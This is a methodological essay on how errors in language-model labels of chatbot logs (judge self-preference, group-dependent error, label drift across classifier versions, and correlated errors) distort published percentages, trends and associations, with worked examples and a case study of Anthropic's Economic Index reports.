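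Ansari and colleagues' results show that a model's preference for its own answers depends on the task. When the judges gave scores from 0 to 5 instead of ranks, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own 0.67 points higher. These raw scores reflect both self-preference and how strict each judge is in general.

Yes-or-no criteria are closer to the labels in studies of chatbot use. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that software can verify, such as "no commas". They measured how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met, and divided the rate for the judge's own replies by the rate for unrelated models' replies. On simple instructions, the ratio was above 1 for 11 of 12 judges, but chance could explain the result for most of them.

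On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook failures in its own code as in other models' code. That ratio exaggerates the practical effect, because GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts and rarely overlooked other models' failures. The ratio may also reflect repeated misunderstanding more than favoritism, since a model that writes a faulty program because it misunderstands the problem may misunderstand it again when checking the program. Either cause produces differential error in a published percentage.

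Studies of labels for chatbot behavior have found weaker and less consistent effects. In *CAREBench* (2026), which analyzed 7,489 verdicts on whether replies were unacceptable from a child-safety perspective, judges were modestly more lenient toward replies from their own model family. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed no consistent preference for their own families when labeling sycophancy, and Claude was slightly stricter with its own outputs.

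*MHSafeEval* (2026) also reports no pattern by model family in labels for harmful counseling replies, but its test is weak. It checked whether a GPT judge and a Gemini judge agreed more on replies from GPT models. But if the GPT judge were lenient toward GPT models and the Gemini judge were not, they would agree less on those replies. Their agreement was only about 60% even on the GPT-3.5 and Gemini replies.

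The results for rankings therefore don't carry over directly to descriptive labels. Labels that imply praise or blame, such as "harmful", may have a small family bias, but a topic label such as "cooking" leaves little room for it. Differences in how graders interpret a definition may matter more. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used automated graders to compare the even-handedness of six models. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a second check on 250 prompts, with GPT-5 as the grader. The GPT-5 and Claude graders' results differed most for Llama 4, which belongs to neither grader's family. GPT-5 sometimes accepted replies that merely called an issue complex, while Claude required equally substantial answers for both sides.

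### Groups that nobody recorded

Software can detect most languages in chatbot logs, but the logs rarely record a user's dialect, ethnicity or age, and users have good reasons not to want a company to guess these. Researchers who infer a user's group from the text can get the wrong error rates for that group, because the features that reveal the group may also cause the classifier's mistakes.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 8% of conversations from the half of a dialect's speakers who use the dialect heavily in writing, and 1% from the half who use it lightly, the same rate as for everyone else. The group's overall false positive rate is 4.5%, which is 3.5 points above the rate for others. If the software used to identify the dialect's speakers recognized only the heavy users, researchers would measure a gap of 7 points, twice the real one. If it instead assigned people to groups partly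 at random, the measured gap would usually be too small.

Lending researchers have studied this problem because lenders often don't know applicants' race and infer it from surnames and addresses. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain when these guesses make disparities look larger or smaller than they are. Using the probability that someone belongs to a group, instead of a yes-or-no guess, still gives a biased estimate if, among people with the same surname and address, the outcome depends on their actual group. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that more data doesn't remove this bias.

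*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus and Mao, 2019) shows that proxies for group membership generally can't determine the exact disparity between groups. Researchers can instead report a range, which may be wide but doesn't require guessing any individual's group. Suppose people check 1,000 conversations without the trait and find that the model wrongly labeled 30 of them as having it. If 300 of the conversations come from members of a group, but nobody knows which 300, the group's false positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

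*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) describes methods that estimate group totals without assigning each person to a group. This suits private logs better than storing a guessed ethnicity next to each conversation. But the estimates still depend on how closely the group classifier's error rates on the logs match those on the data used to measure them.

Researchers can avoid the problem by asking volunteers who donate their conversations which groups they belong to. These conversations show how people actually write. Researchers can also isolate the effect of dialect or language by writing matched versions of the same message, as Törnberg did, and comparing the labels. A classifier that labels matched messages differently needs fixing, even if nobody knows how many users write in each dialect or language.

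### Separate checks and small samples

The obvious remedy for differential error is to measure sensitivity and specificity separately in each group, but this requires a lot of reading. In the example at the start of this section, researchers would need about 420 conversations without the trait in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in specificity, and about 200 with the trait for the same chance of detecting the difference in sensitivity. At a prevalence of 5%, finding those 200 means reading about 4,000 random conversations per language. For ten languages, this would take one person more than 650 hours at a minute per conversation.

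A random sample from the whole corpus contains too few conversations from most groups to estimate each group's error rates well. In *ShareChat*, English accounts for 61.8% of conversations, Japanese for 18.0% and every other language for less than 3%. A random sample of 500 would include about 309 conversations in English, 90 in Japanese and fewer than 15 in most other languages. Even if people found no false positives among 15 conversations without the trait, the false positive rate for that language could be as high as 18%. Researchers can sample more from small groups and then weight the results when calculating overall error rates.

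Comparing matched messages takes fewer labels because both versions have the same content. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 119 pairs of scores for the same answers would give them a 90% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, researchers should expect one significant difference by chance. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) handles this by leaving out groups with fewer than 30 labels and using a stricter threshold. The study compared groups of human raters, not groups of writers. None of its 21 tests met the stricter threshold, but this doesn't show that the error rates are equal. In one dataset, the model's labels differed from 38% of Black raters' labels, compared with 23% to 30% for other ethnic groups.

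Separate corrections also make the results less precise. If researchers estimated specificity from 400 conversations in each of the two languages, the corrected difference would be close to zero on average, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way. That margin is slightly larger than the false gap of 2.35 points that the correction removes, so a real difference of 2 points would probably go unnoticed.

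Checking label accuracy separately for each group is most valuable when researchers plan to publish a comparison between the groups. *ShareChat* reports that Claude fully met 88% of user goals and Perplexity 67%. People checked 133 goals across all five chatbots and found the labels 87.4% accurate. If the goals were evenly spread, there were about 27 per chatbot, so the accuracy for each would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. Differences in label accuracy between Claude and Perplexity could explain a good part of the gap in their results.

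When separate checks aren't possible, researchers can calculate how unequal the errors would have to be to produce a published difference. In the example of medical questions, a difference of 2.5 points in false positive rates would be enough. By contrast, *ShareChat* labels 63.3% of requests on Perplexity and 34.2% on ChatGPT as information seeking. If the true shares were equal, the classifier's errors on the two platforms would have to differ by about 29 points, for example by overstating the share by about 15 points on Perplexity and understating it by about 15 on ChatGPT. That is very unlikely, especially since Perplexity is a search tool.

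## Changes in labels when the classifier or its prompt changes

Error rates can differ between periods as well as between groups of users. Researchers who publish updates of the same statistic every few months tend to switch to newer models and revise their prompts, and the new classifier makes different mistakes from the old one. The same conversations can then receive different labels, which is called label drift. On a chart of the published percentages, label drift looks the same as a change in how people use chatbots.

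### Four reasons for a different percentage

Apart from sampling error, a percentage can differ between two reports for four reasons. Researchers can isolate each one by holding the other three constant.

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Random variation between runs | Same conversations, prompt and model, labeled twice |
| A new prompt | Same conversations and model, both prompts |
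| A new model | Same conversations and prompt, both models |
| A change in the conversations | Same prompt and model, conversations from both periods |

The last comparison can still mislead if the newer conversations are harder to label.

A language model may label a conversation "work" in one run and "personal" in the next because it calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks among the likely ones at random. Many services let researchers turn off the random choice, but small differences in how the servers do the arithmetic can still change the label when two labels are almost equally probable.

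This variation has little effect on large totals. Suppose a classifier labels a million conversations, and 40,000 of them each have an independent 50% chance of being flagged in any run. Two runs would disagree on about 20,000 conversations, or 2%. But the number flagged in each run would typically be within a few hundred of the average, a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point. The variation matters more when researchers look at individual conversations or have a small sample. They can then run the classifier several times and keep the most common label, although this won't fix a mistake it makes every time.

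A new prompt or model tends to change many borderline labels in the same direction. If a classifier flagged half of the 40,000 borderline conversations in a sample of one million, and new wording led it to flag all of them, the published share of flagged conversations would rise by two percentage points.

### How much the wording matters

*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) warns that changing the capitalization, punctuation or word order of a prompt can change accuracy significantly, in some cases from the best available to almost chance. The studies it cites are from 2021 and 2023, so the extreme cases involve old models. In the test by Nemkova and colleagues, the F1 scores of commercial models barely changed with the language of the instructions.

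However, the percentage of conversations flagged can change even when the F1 score doesn't. Suppose one prompt gives a sensitivity of 80% and a precision of 90%, and another gives a sensitivity of 90% and a precision of 80%. Both have an F1 score of about 0.85. If the true prevalence is 10%, the first prompt flags 8.9% of conversations and the second flags 11.3%.

The guide recommends writing several paraphrases of a prompt, running them on part of the data and measuring how well the labels agree, for example with Krippendorff's alpha. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) automated this kind of check in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*. Their software calculates a Prompt Stability Score, which measures agreement across repeated runs and across prompts with similar meanings. They developed the method using six datasets, twelve outcomes and about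 3.1 million labels. The input averaged about 100 tokens per label, or roughly 75 English words, so the texts were much shorter than many chatbot conversations. Labels for long conversations could be less stable, because the classifier has more passages to weigh against one another.

The guide describes a stability test as a useful shortcut that doesn't require validation. Barrie and colleagues more cautiously call stability necessary but not sufficient for accuracy. Their position is easier to defend, because labels can be reliable without being valid. Instability is a clearer warning, although the percentage of conversations given a label may still be about right if the label changes cancel out.

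Researchers often revise a prompt to change a definition, whereas a paraphrase is meant to preserve the meaning. In the study of Claude's values, for example, the classifier that also counted strongly implied values found that users expressed values in a much larger share of conversations. A stability score can't determine which definition to use, and a chart that switched definitions would show a jump even if every label were correct.

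Asking a model to reason before it answers can also change the labels. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) tested this for its new measures of Claude use and kept it for three of them, including the estimate of how long a task would take a person, because it substantially improved performance. For judging whether Claude had completed a task, a simple prompt matched human ratings better than a detailed one. The report compared the classifiers with a researcher's labels on a small set of feedback conversations, so the best choice might be different for other conversations.

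The best prompt for one model may not be the best for its successor. Krakowska, Rauner and Schoonvelde tested six open-weight models on four political science tasks. They note that most evaluations cover a single model or configuration, so researchers know little about how these choices interact. When a study changes the prompt and the model at once, labeling the same sample with all four combinations of old and new prompt and model would show how much each change contributed and whether the new prompt affects both models in the same way.

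### Models that change or disappear

Many researchers use hosted models, which run on a company's servers. The model name in their requests may refer to whichever version is newest, so the company can replace the model while the researchers' code stays the same. Some companies offer dated versions, which are safer for research. But a company could still change the safety filters or other software around a dated version, and users would have no direct way to notice.

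*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) compared a few fixed versions of the model. *ChatLog* (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, drawn from 21 benchmarks, both monthly and daily, to catch smaller changes between versions. It treated the model as a black box that might change for budgetary, engineering or legal reasons, and didn't try to find out why it had changed. Those models are long out of date, but the method still works for classifiers. A team can label the same few thousand conversations every week and investigate if the percentage given a label changes by more than it varies between repeated runs.

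Companies eventually retire old models. Outside researchers can then reanalyze the labels they saved, but they can't reproduce them or apply the same classifier to new conversations. Publishing the prompt doesn't solve this, because the classifier also includes the model. Researchers who use a model with downloadable weights can keep a copy, and a company that labels logs with its own model can keep the old version running internally.

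### A jump with no change in use

In an invented corpus, 10% of conversations ask for legal advice, both before and after the researchers replace their classifier.

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 92% |
| Specificity | 98% | 96% |
| Legal questions flagged, as a share of the corpus | 8.0% | 9.2% |
| Other conversations flagged, as a share of the corpus | 1.8% | 3.6% |
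| Apparent prevalence | 9.8% | 12.8% |

The published figure rises by three percentage points, and a journalist could report that requests for legal advice had grown by almost a third. The new classifier finds more of the real legal questions, but its estimate is further from the true share. The old classifier's estimate was closer because it missed about as many legal questions as it wrongly flagged.

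Researchers can measure the jump by labeling the same conversations with both versions. Suppose they do this for a random 10,000.

| | New classifier flags | New classifier does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier flags | 850 | 130 | 980 |
| Old classifier does not | 430 | 8,590 | 9,020 |
| Total | 1,280 | 8,720 | 10,000 |

The difference is (430 − 130) / 10,000, or three percentage points, with a 95% margin of about half a point. If each classifier had labeled a separate random sample of 10,000, the margin would have been almost twice as large, because the two samples would also have contained different conversations.

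The table doesn't show whether the 430 conversations that only the new classifier flags are legal questions that the old one missed or false alarms. To find out which version makes fewer mistakes, people need to read only the 560 conversations on which the two disagree, since the versions are both right or both wrong on the rest. Suppose 160 of the 430 are real legal questions, and so are 40 of the 130 that only the old classifier flags. The new classifier is then right in 160 + 90 = 250 of the disputed cases and the old one in 270 + 40 = 310, so the old classifier is slightly more accurate overall, despite its lower sensitivity. Reading these 560 conversations still wouldn't reveal the true prevalence, because both versions can mislabel the same conversation.

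**When the jump changes size.** Researchers might try to keep the series comparable by subtracting three points from every later figure. But the size of the jump depends on the true prevalence, p:

jump = p × (0.92 − 0.80) + (1 − p) × (0.04 − 0.02)

The jump between the old and new classifiers is 3 points at a prevalence of 10% and 5 points at 30%. If legal questions rose to 30% of conversations, the new classifier would flag 30.4%, and subtracting 3 points would give 27.4%. The old classifier would have flagged 25.4%, so the adjusted chart would exaggerate the growth by 2 points. The jump can also change when prevalence doesn't, for example if people start asking legal questions in the middle of other tasks and only one of the classifiers flags them.

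Researchers therefore need to repeat the comparison on recent conversations for as long as the old model is available. Each switch also adds uncertainty. If a series has gone through three switches and each adjustment has an independent margin of half a point, the combined margin is about 0.9 points.

**Relabeling the archive.** Another option is to run the new classifier on all the old conversations and replace the earlier figures. The whole series then comes from one classifier, so the switch no longer causes a jump, and nobody has to assume that the jump stayed the same. The series still contains the new classifier's mistakes.

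Relabeling requires the old conversations, which a company may have to delete under its retention policy. Keeping private chats for years just to make a chart consistent would be hard to justify to users. The conversations that remain may also be unrepresentative, because users can delete their own, and those who do may have discussed more sensitive subjects. If the pipeline kept only summaries, researchers can't run the new classifier on the original text.

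Cost is a smaller obstacle, because relabeling a random 10,000 conversations from each past period would usually give a good estimate for a common trait. Comparing the new labels with the old ones would show whether the jump had changed over time. For long-term checks, researchers can also keep a fixed set of public conversations and label it with every new version. This avoids the retention problem, but a set collected in 2023 can't show how two classifiers differ on current conversations.

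### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Economic Index is a useful test case because Anthropic has published several reports using the same basic categories and has disclosed some changes to its classifiers. After the first paper, by Handa and colleagues, Anthropic (2025) released a second report with data from the 11 days after it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It found that the balance between automation and augmentation was essentially unchanged, but that Learning, in which users ask for information or explanations, had risen from about 23% to 28% of conversations.

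Between the two samples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the classifier, and it also wrote most of the replies in the new conversations. Anthropic also stopped removing conversations unrelated to an occupation. People with no work task in mind may often want an explanation, so dropping this filter could have raised the Learning share by itself, although the company says that results were similar with and without the filter.

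Anthropic also says that the new classifier was more accurate on its internal benchmarks. That is a good reason to switch, but it doesn't make the old and new percentages comparable. If the old classifier missed many Learning conversations that the new one catches, the percentage would rise even if people's use hadn't changed. The report doesn't compare the two models' labels on the same conversations, so the cause of the five-point rise is uncertain.

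In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) handled the next change of classifier better. They labeled conversations from August 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4 and found that automation had reached 49%. When they labeled the same conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous classifier, they got 45%.

| Conversations from | Classifier | Automation | Augmentation |
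|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | about 47% |
| August 2025, relabeled | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | not reported |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 52% |

The remaining conversations fit neither pattern. The first paper left those out, which is why it gave automation as 43%.

The rerun supports the claim that people were delegating more, but it suggests a much smaller increase than the published one. If automation was still about 41% in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already the classifier, it rose by about four points under that classifier. The published rise was eight points, so about half of it would have come from the switch to Sonnet 4.

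The rerun also undermines one of the report's main findings. In September 2025, Appel and colleagues wrote that automation had exceeded augmentation for the first time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the old classifier, labeled only 45% of the conversations as automation. Automation would exceed augmentation at that share only if more than 10% of conversations fit neither pattern, and Sonnet 4 found that only 3.9% did. Augmentation was therefore probably still ahead under the old classifier, at around 51%. The 45% appears in a footnote, so readers could easily miss that the order of the two categories depended on the classifier.

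The next report found that automation had fallen back to 45% in November 2025 and that augmentation led again. In January 2026, Appel and colleagues suggested that new features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. But they had also replaced Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 as the classifier. They wrote in a footnote that the effects of using different models "tend to be modest", but gave no figure for this switch.

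A four-point effect is modest compared with a share of 45%, but it is as large as the reported fall in automation between August and November. If Sonnet 4.5 labels conversations as Sonnet 4 did, the fall is real, but if it labels them as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, automation didn't change. Labeling the November sample with Sonnet 4 as well would have shown how much of the fall came from the new classifier.

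Both reports note that the shifts appeared across many occupations, which is evidence against the explanation that people had simply brought Claude a different mix of tasks. This breadth doesn't make label drift less likely, because a classifier that had become more likely to label a conversation Directive would probably do so for programmers, teachers and accountants alike.

Anthropic's March 2026 report compares November 2025 with February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, so work stayed at about 46%. The company attributes the changes to winter breaks in some countries and an influx of casual users. A change in where the classifier draws the line between studying and personal curiosity could produce the same figures, but to explain the whole fall, this drift would have had to move more than a third of coursework to another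 category. If winter breaks caused the fall, coursework should have fallen most in countries where students were on break, which drift doesn't predict.

Label drift is harder to rule out for the smaller changes in that report. The estimated time a person would need to do a task alone fell by about 2 minutes, from an average of 3.1 hours in November. With a million conversations in each sample, the difference was statistically significant. But the test accounts only for sampling error, and a slightly different prompt or model could easily change the estimates by 1%, which is about the size of this drop. Anthropic had tested these measures mainly for "directional accuracy", meaning roughly that higher estimates go with higher true values. A classifier can meet that standard and still give estimates that are all a few minutes too high.

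Changes to a product can also change the records, even when the classifier stays the same. Anthropic reports that its coding tool, Claude Code, splits a job into smaller API calls, and that the classifier labels these as separate tasks. As Claude Code's share of API traffic grew, coding spread across more task categories. The logs did change, but programmers weren't necessarily asking for a wider range of things.

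The June 2026 report created another break in the series by combining ordinary chats with conversations in Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks. Its figures for personal use average roughly 39% over a week if each day counts equally. That is lower than February's 42%, but the difference doesn't show that personal use declined, because the products covered and the sampling method both changed.

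The new daily sampling should make drift easier to spot. If Anthropic replaced a classifier on a known date, the labels would probably jump overnight, whereas most of users' habits change more slowly. Holidays, news and product launches can also cause sudden changes, so the company would still need to label some of the same conversations with both versions of the classifier.

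## How labeling errors distort associations and trends

Researchers also use labels to find associations and trends, for example whether lonely users have longer conversations or whether emotional use is growing. Labeling errors can make such findings look weaker or stronger than they really are. Many people believe that errors can only weaken an association, so the true association must be at least as strong as the observed one. For example, *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ* argues that if errors in measuring fluoride are unrelated to IQ scores, the true association between fluoride and lower scores may be stronger than the observed one. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives the same rule "with some exceptions", and these exceptions are common in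 studies of chatbot conversations.

### When equal errors weaken a finding

Suppose researchers compare how often two groups of users ask for medical advice, and the classifier has the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) in both groups. By the earlier formula for apparent prevalence, a group with a true share of p has an apparent share of:

q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p

The first term is the same for both groups, so it disappears when one share is subtracted from the other:

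observed difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference

With a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, the difference between two groups' shares is multiplied by 0.80. True shares of 30% and 20% appear as 29% and 21%, so a difference of 10 points becomes 8. Ratios can shrink much more. If the true shares were 2% and 1%, the classifier would flag 6.6% and 5.8%, and the first share would appear 14% higher than the second instead of twice as high.

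The loss is often larger when the classifier defines the groups. Suppose it flags health conversations, and server records show without error whether each user returned the next day. The result now depends on precision and on negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged conversations that lack the trait. If users return after a share y₁ of health conversations and y₀ of the others, and the classifier's errors are unrelated to who returns, then:

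return rate among flagged = precision × y₁ + (1 − precision) × y₀

return rate among unflagged = (1 − NPV) × y₁ + NPV × y₀

observed difference = (precision + NPV − 1) × (y₁ − y₀)

If 5% of conversations are about health, the same classifier has a precision of 47% and an NPV of 99%. The factor is then 0.46, which shrinks a difference of 10 points to about 4.6 points. The difference shrinks this much because more than half of the flagged conversations aren't about health. If half of all conversations were about health, the difference would be 8.1 points.

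Some labeling errors don't weaken a finding. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives an example in which researchers predict students' performance from how specific their goals are. Systematic error that added the same amount to every goal score left the slope at 0.49 because it moved all the points sideways together, while random error flattened the slope.

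These results describe the average over many samples. In a single small study, chance can more than offset the weakening. If researchers drew 200 conversations from each group in the first example, only observed differences above about 8.4 points would be statistically significant. Those significant differences would average nearly 12 points, more than the true 10. A significant result from a small sample is therefore poor evidence that the true association is even stronger. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust* cites a simulation in which overestimates became more likely as the true effect got smaller. The problem mostly disappears in samples of millions of conversations, and it is smaller for a large body of studies, as in the fluoride debate.

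### When equal errors exaggerate or invent a finding

*Lung cancer and diesel exhaust* also warns that equal errors can exaggerate an effect when there are more than two categories. Suppose a classifier sorts conversations into no distress, mild distress and severe distress. Users return the next day after 20% of conversations with no distress or mild distress, and after 40% of those with severe distress. There are 1,000 mild and 1,000 severe conversations, and the classifier's only error is to label a quarter of the severe ones as mild, equally often whether or not the user returns. The conversations labeled mild then have a return rate of (200 + 100) / 1,250, or 24%. Mild distress therefore appears to be associated with a higher return rate than no distress, although the true rate is 20% for both.

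Labeling errors that weaken associations between individual conversations can exaggerate associations between countries or occupations. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains that this happens when individuals are misclassified at the same rates in every group. Suppose health questions make up 10% of conversations in one country and 30% in another, and the share of users who pay for the chatbot is 10 points higher in the second. Paid use then rises by half a point for each additional point of health use, a slope of 0.50. The classifier from the first example would report health shares of 13% and 29%, which would narrow the gap from 20 points to 16 and raise the slope to about 0.63.

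Random noise in a score can also become unequal error between groups once researchers divide the score into categories, as *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* reports for medical tests. Suppose a model rates distress from 0 to 100, and researchers count every conversation above 50 as distressed. If one group's ordinary conversations mostly score around 45 and the other's around 20, the same noise will push far more of the first group's conversations above 50.

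*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) explains how labeling errors affect a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one or more other variables, called predictors. Random errors pull the result toward zero when there is only one predictor. With several predictors, even random errors can make an effect look too large. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, who wrote the paper, call it a widespread misconception that labeling error always pulls results toward zero.

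This often happens when researchers use an imperfect label to control for a variable. Suppose a chatbot completes 80% of coding tasks and 60% of other tasks, regardless of device. Coding makes up 60% of desktop conversations but only 20% of mobile ones. The researchers suspect that coding explains why desktop users have more success, so they label topics with the same classifier and compare the devices within each topic.

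| Success rate | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| Labeled coding | 79.2% | 76.2% |
| Labeled other | 63.8% | 60.8% |

If the topic labels were correct, the difference in success between devices would disappear within each topic. With the classifier's labels, desktop users' success rate still seems 3 points higher in both topics, because the conversations given each label are a different mix of real coding and other tasks on each device. This happens even though the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both devices.

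### When one model assigns both labels

Equal errors also have to be independent of errors in the other variable, as *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* notes. Studies of chatbot logs often break this condition because the same model assigns all of a conversation's labels.

Suppose researchers want to know whether chatbots flatter lonely users more than other users, and they have 10,000 conversations to study. Of these, 1,000 are role-play and contain no real loneliness or flattery. In the other 9,000, loneliness and flattery each occur in 10% of conversations, independently of each other. The classifier labels those 9,000 perfectly, but it mistakes fiction for fact and labels every role-play as containing both loneliness and flattery.

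| | Flagged as flattery | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as lonely | 1,090 | 810 | 1,900 |
| Not flagged as lonely | 810 | 7,290 | 8,100 |
| Total | 1,900 | 8,100 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags flattery in 57% of the conversations it flags as lonely and in 10% of the rest. Almost all of this association comes from 1,000 conversations in which both labels are wrong.

Checking each label separately would show 90% accuracy but wouldn't reveal that the labels are wrong on the same conversations. If role-play made up only 1% of the corpus, each label would be 99% accurate, but flattery would still appear in 18% of the conversations flagged as lonely, compared with 10% of the others.

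*Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of this in audio from recorders that young children wear. Software counts how often each type of speaker makes a sound. In 6,638 clips of 15 seconds, human labels showed no correlation between sounds from the child wearing the recorder and sounds from other children (−0.01). LENA, a commercial system, gave a correlation of 0.07, and the open-source Voice Type Classifier gave 0.39, even though it is slightly more accurate overall. Software can create a false correlation by attributing part of one child's speech to another, because a single talkative child then raises both counts.

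Researchers could have a different model label each trait. Psychologists have long used a similar approach, the multitrait-multimethod design, which *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) connects to language models that judge text. If loneliness and flattery are strongly associated when one model assigns both labels, but only weakly when a different model assigns each, shared errors probably explain much of the association.

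But the association could also stay strong because both models misread role-play. *JABER* (2026) cites evidence that errors are substantially correlated across models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends combining many sets of labels, which leaves smaller and more random errors that mainly weaken associations. That works for errors that vary from one set to the next, but if every model labels role-play as lonely, the combined label will too. People can find shared errors by labeling both traits in the same conversations and counting how often the classifier gets both wrong.

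**Mirrored values.** Shared errors may also affect the finding that Claude mirrors users' values, because the same Claude model labeled the user's values, Claude's values and the type of response. Huang and colleagues report mirroring, such as answering a wish for authenticity with authenticity, in about 20% of conversations where Claude supported the user's values, but only 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them.

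The definitions also overlap. The model was instructed to identify Claude's values by looking for places where the reply endorsed the user's values and helped the user achieve them. If a user wants an authentic-sounding wedding toast and Claude writes one, the model can correctly list authenticity as a value for both. Some of the mirroring, and part of the contrast between support and resistance, therefore follows from the definition. The 20% is weak evidence that Claude adopts users' values beyond helping them do what they asked.

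But Claude also tended to express honesty when users expressed values such as deception, and a labeler that merely repeated the user's values wouldn't produce that pattern. Researchers could test mirroring more cleanly by having one model list users' values from their messages alone and another list Claude's values from its replies alone. They could then compare the number of matches with the number they get after pairing each reply with a different user's message about a similar task.

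### When errors depend on the group or the outcome

Unequal error rates can distort a comparison between groups even when the overall percentage is right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows this for studies that use language models in place of human participants. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the measurements are too high by δ/2 on average in one and too low by δ/2 in the other. The errors average zero, but the observed difference between the groups is off by δ. Similarly, a classifier that overstated one group's share by 2 percentage points and understated the other's by 2 would get the overall percentage right but the difference between the groups wrong by 4 points.

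*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that ignoring labeling error can bias later analysis even when more than 90% of labels are right. In one example, TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared labels from Perspective, a toxicity classifier, with human labels on 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it wrongly marked comments as toxic more often when the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity.

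This led to one false effect and one missed effect. When the researchers predicted toxicity from the number of likes and whether the writer disclosed an identity, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic under Perspective's labels but not under human labels. When they predicted disclosure from likes and toxicity, Perspective's labels obscured a direct relationship between likes and disclosure. The false effect was small, but even a slight bias can be statistically significant in a dataset this large, and company logs are larger still.

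TeBlunthuis and colleagues also ran simulations with much less accurate classifiers. In one, labels with 72% accuracy and random errors shrank the estimated effect toward zero. In another, the accuracy was 74%, but the errors depended on the outcome, and the estimated effect had the wrong sign. Accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two cases. Of 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that the researchers reviewed, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for labeling error.

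Language models make systematic errors of this kind too. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) tested them on interviews and found that the models' errors were related to whether the interviewee was a refugee and to the gender of the interviewee's eldest child. Using the models' labels to study either characteristic gave misleading results.

*Benchmark Illusion* repeated two published studies with labels from eight newer models. The first was a trial of a literacy program with 5,494 young students, in which people had scored the students' essays. The program's effect on social studies writing was 0.44 with the human scores and, as the common belief predicts, smaller with every model's scores, at between 0.19 and 0.35. Gemma-3-27B's scores gave the effect closest to the original, although gpt-oss-120B's scores correlated best with the human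 ones.

The second study found that Russian state television credited officials with good economic news more than it linked them to bad news, by about 24 percentage points. Labels from some models reproduced this result, but labels from two of the eight gave the opposite one. Human labels may also be wrong, especially for implied credit or blame, but estimates with opposite signs can't both be right. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) also found that the direction of labeling bias differs between models, and warns that researchers who switch models partway through a project could reverse their conclusion without noticing.

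### How often conclusions change

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They use "hacking" to mean reaching a false result through the choice of model, prompt or settings, deliberately or by accident. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks, such as identifying the political leaning of a manifesto. The tasks came from 21 datasets, and each was run with five to seven prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one set of texts than in another, and compared the results with those from human labels.

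| Source of labels | Overall error | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The rate of false differences is a share of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference. The rates of missed and reversed differences are shares of the hypotheses for which human labels showed one. The overall error is the sum of the three rates divided by two, which gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight.

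The last row is the best test of the common belief. Random labels are pure noise, so analyses using them missed nearly every real difference and rarely produced a false one. Analyses using GPT-4o's labels missed far fewer real differences but produced more than three times as many false ones, which suggests that many of GPT-4o's errors were related to the groups. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 41% on average.

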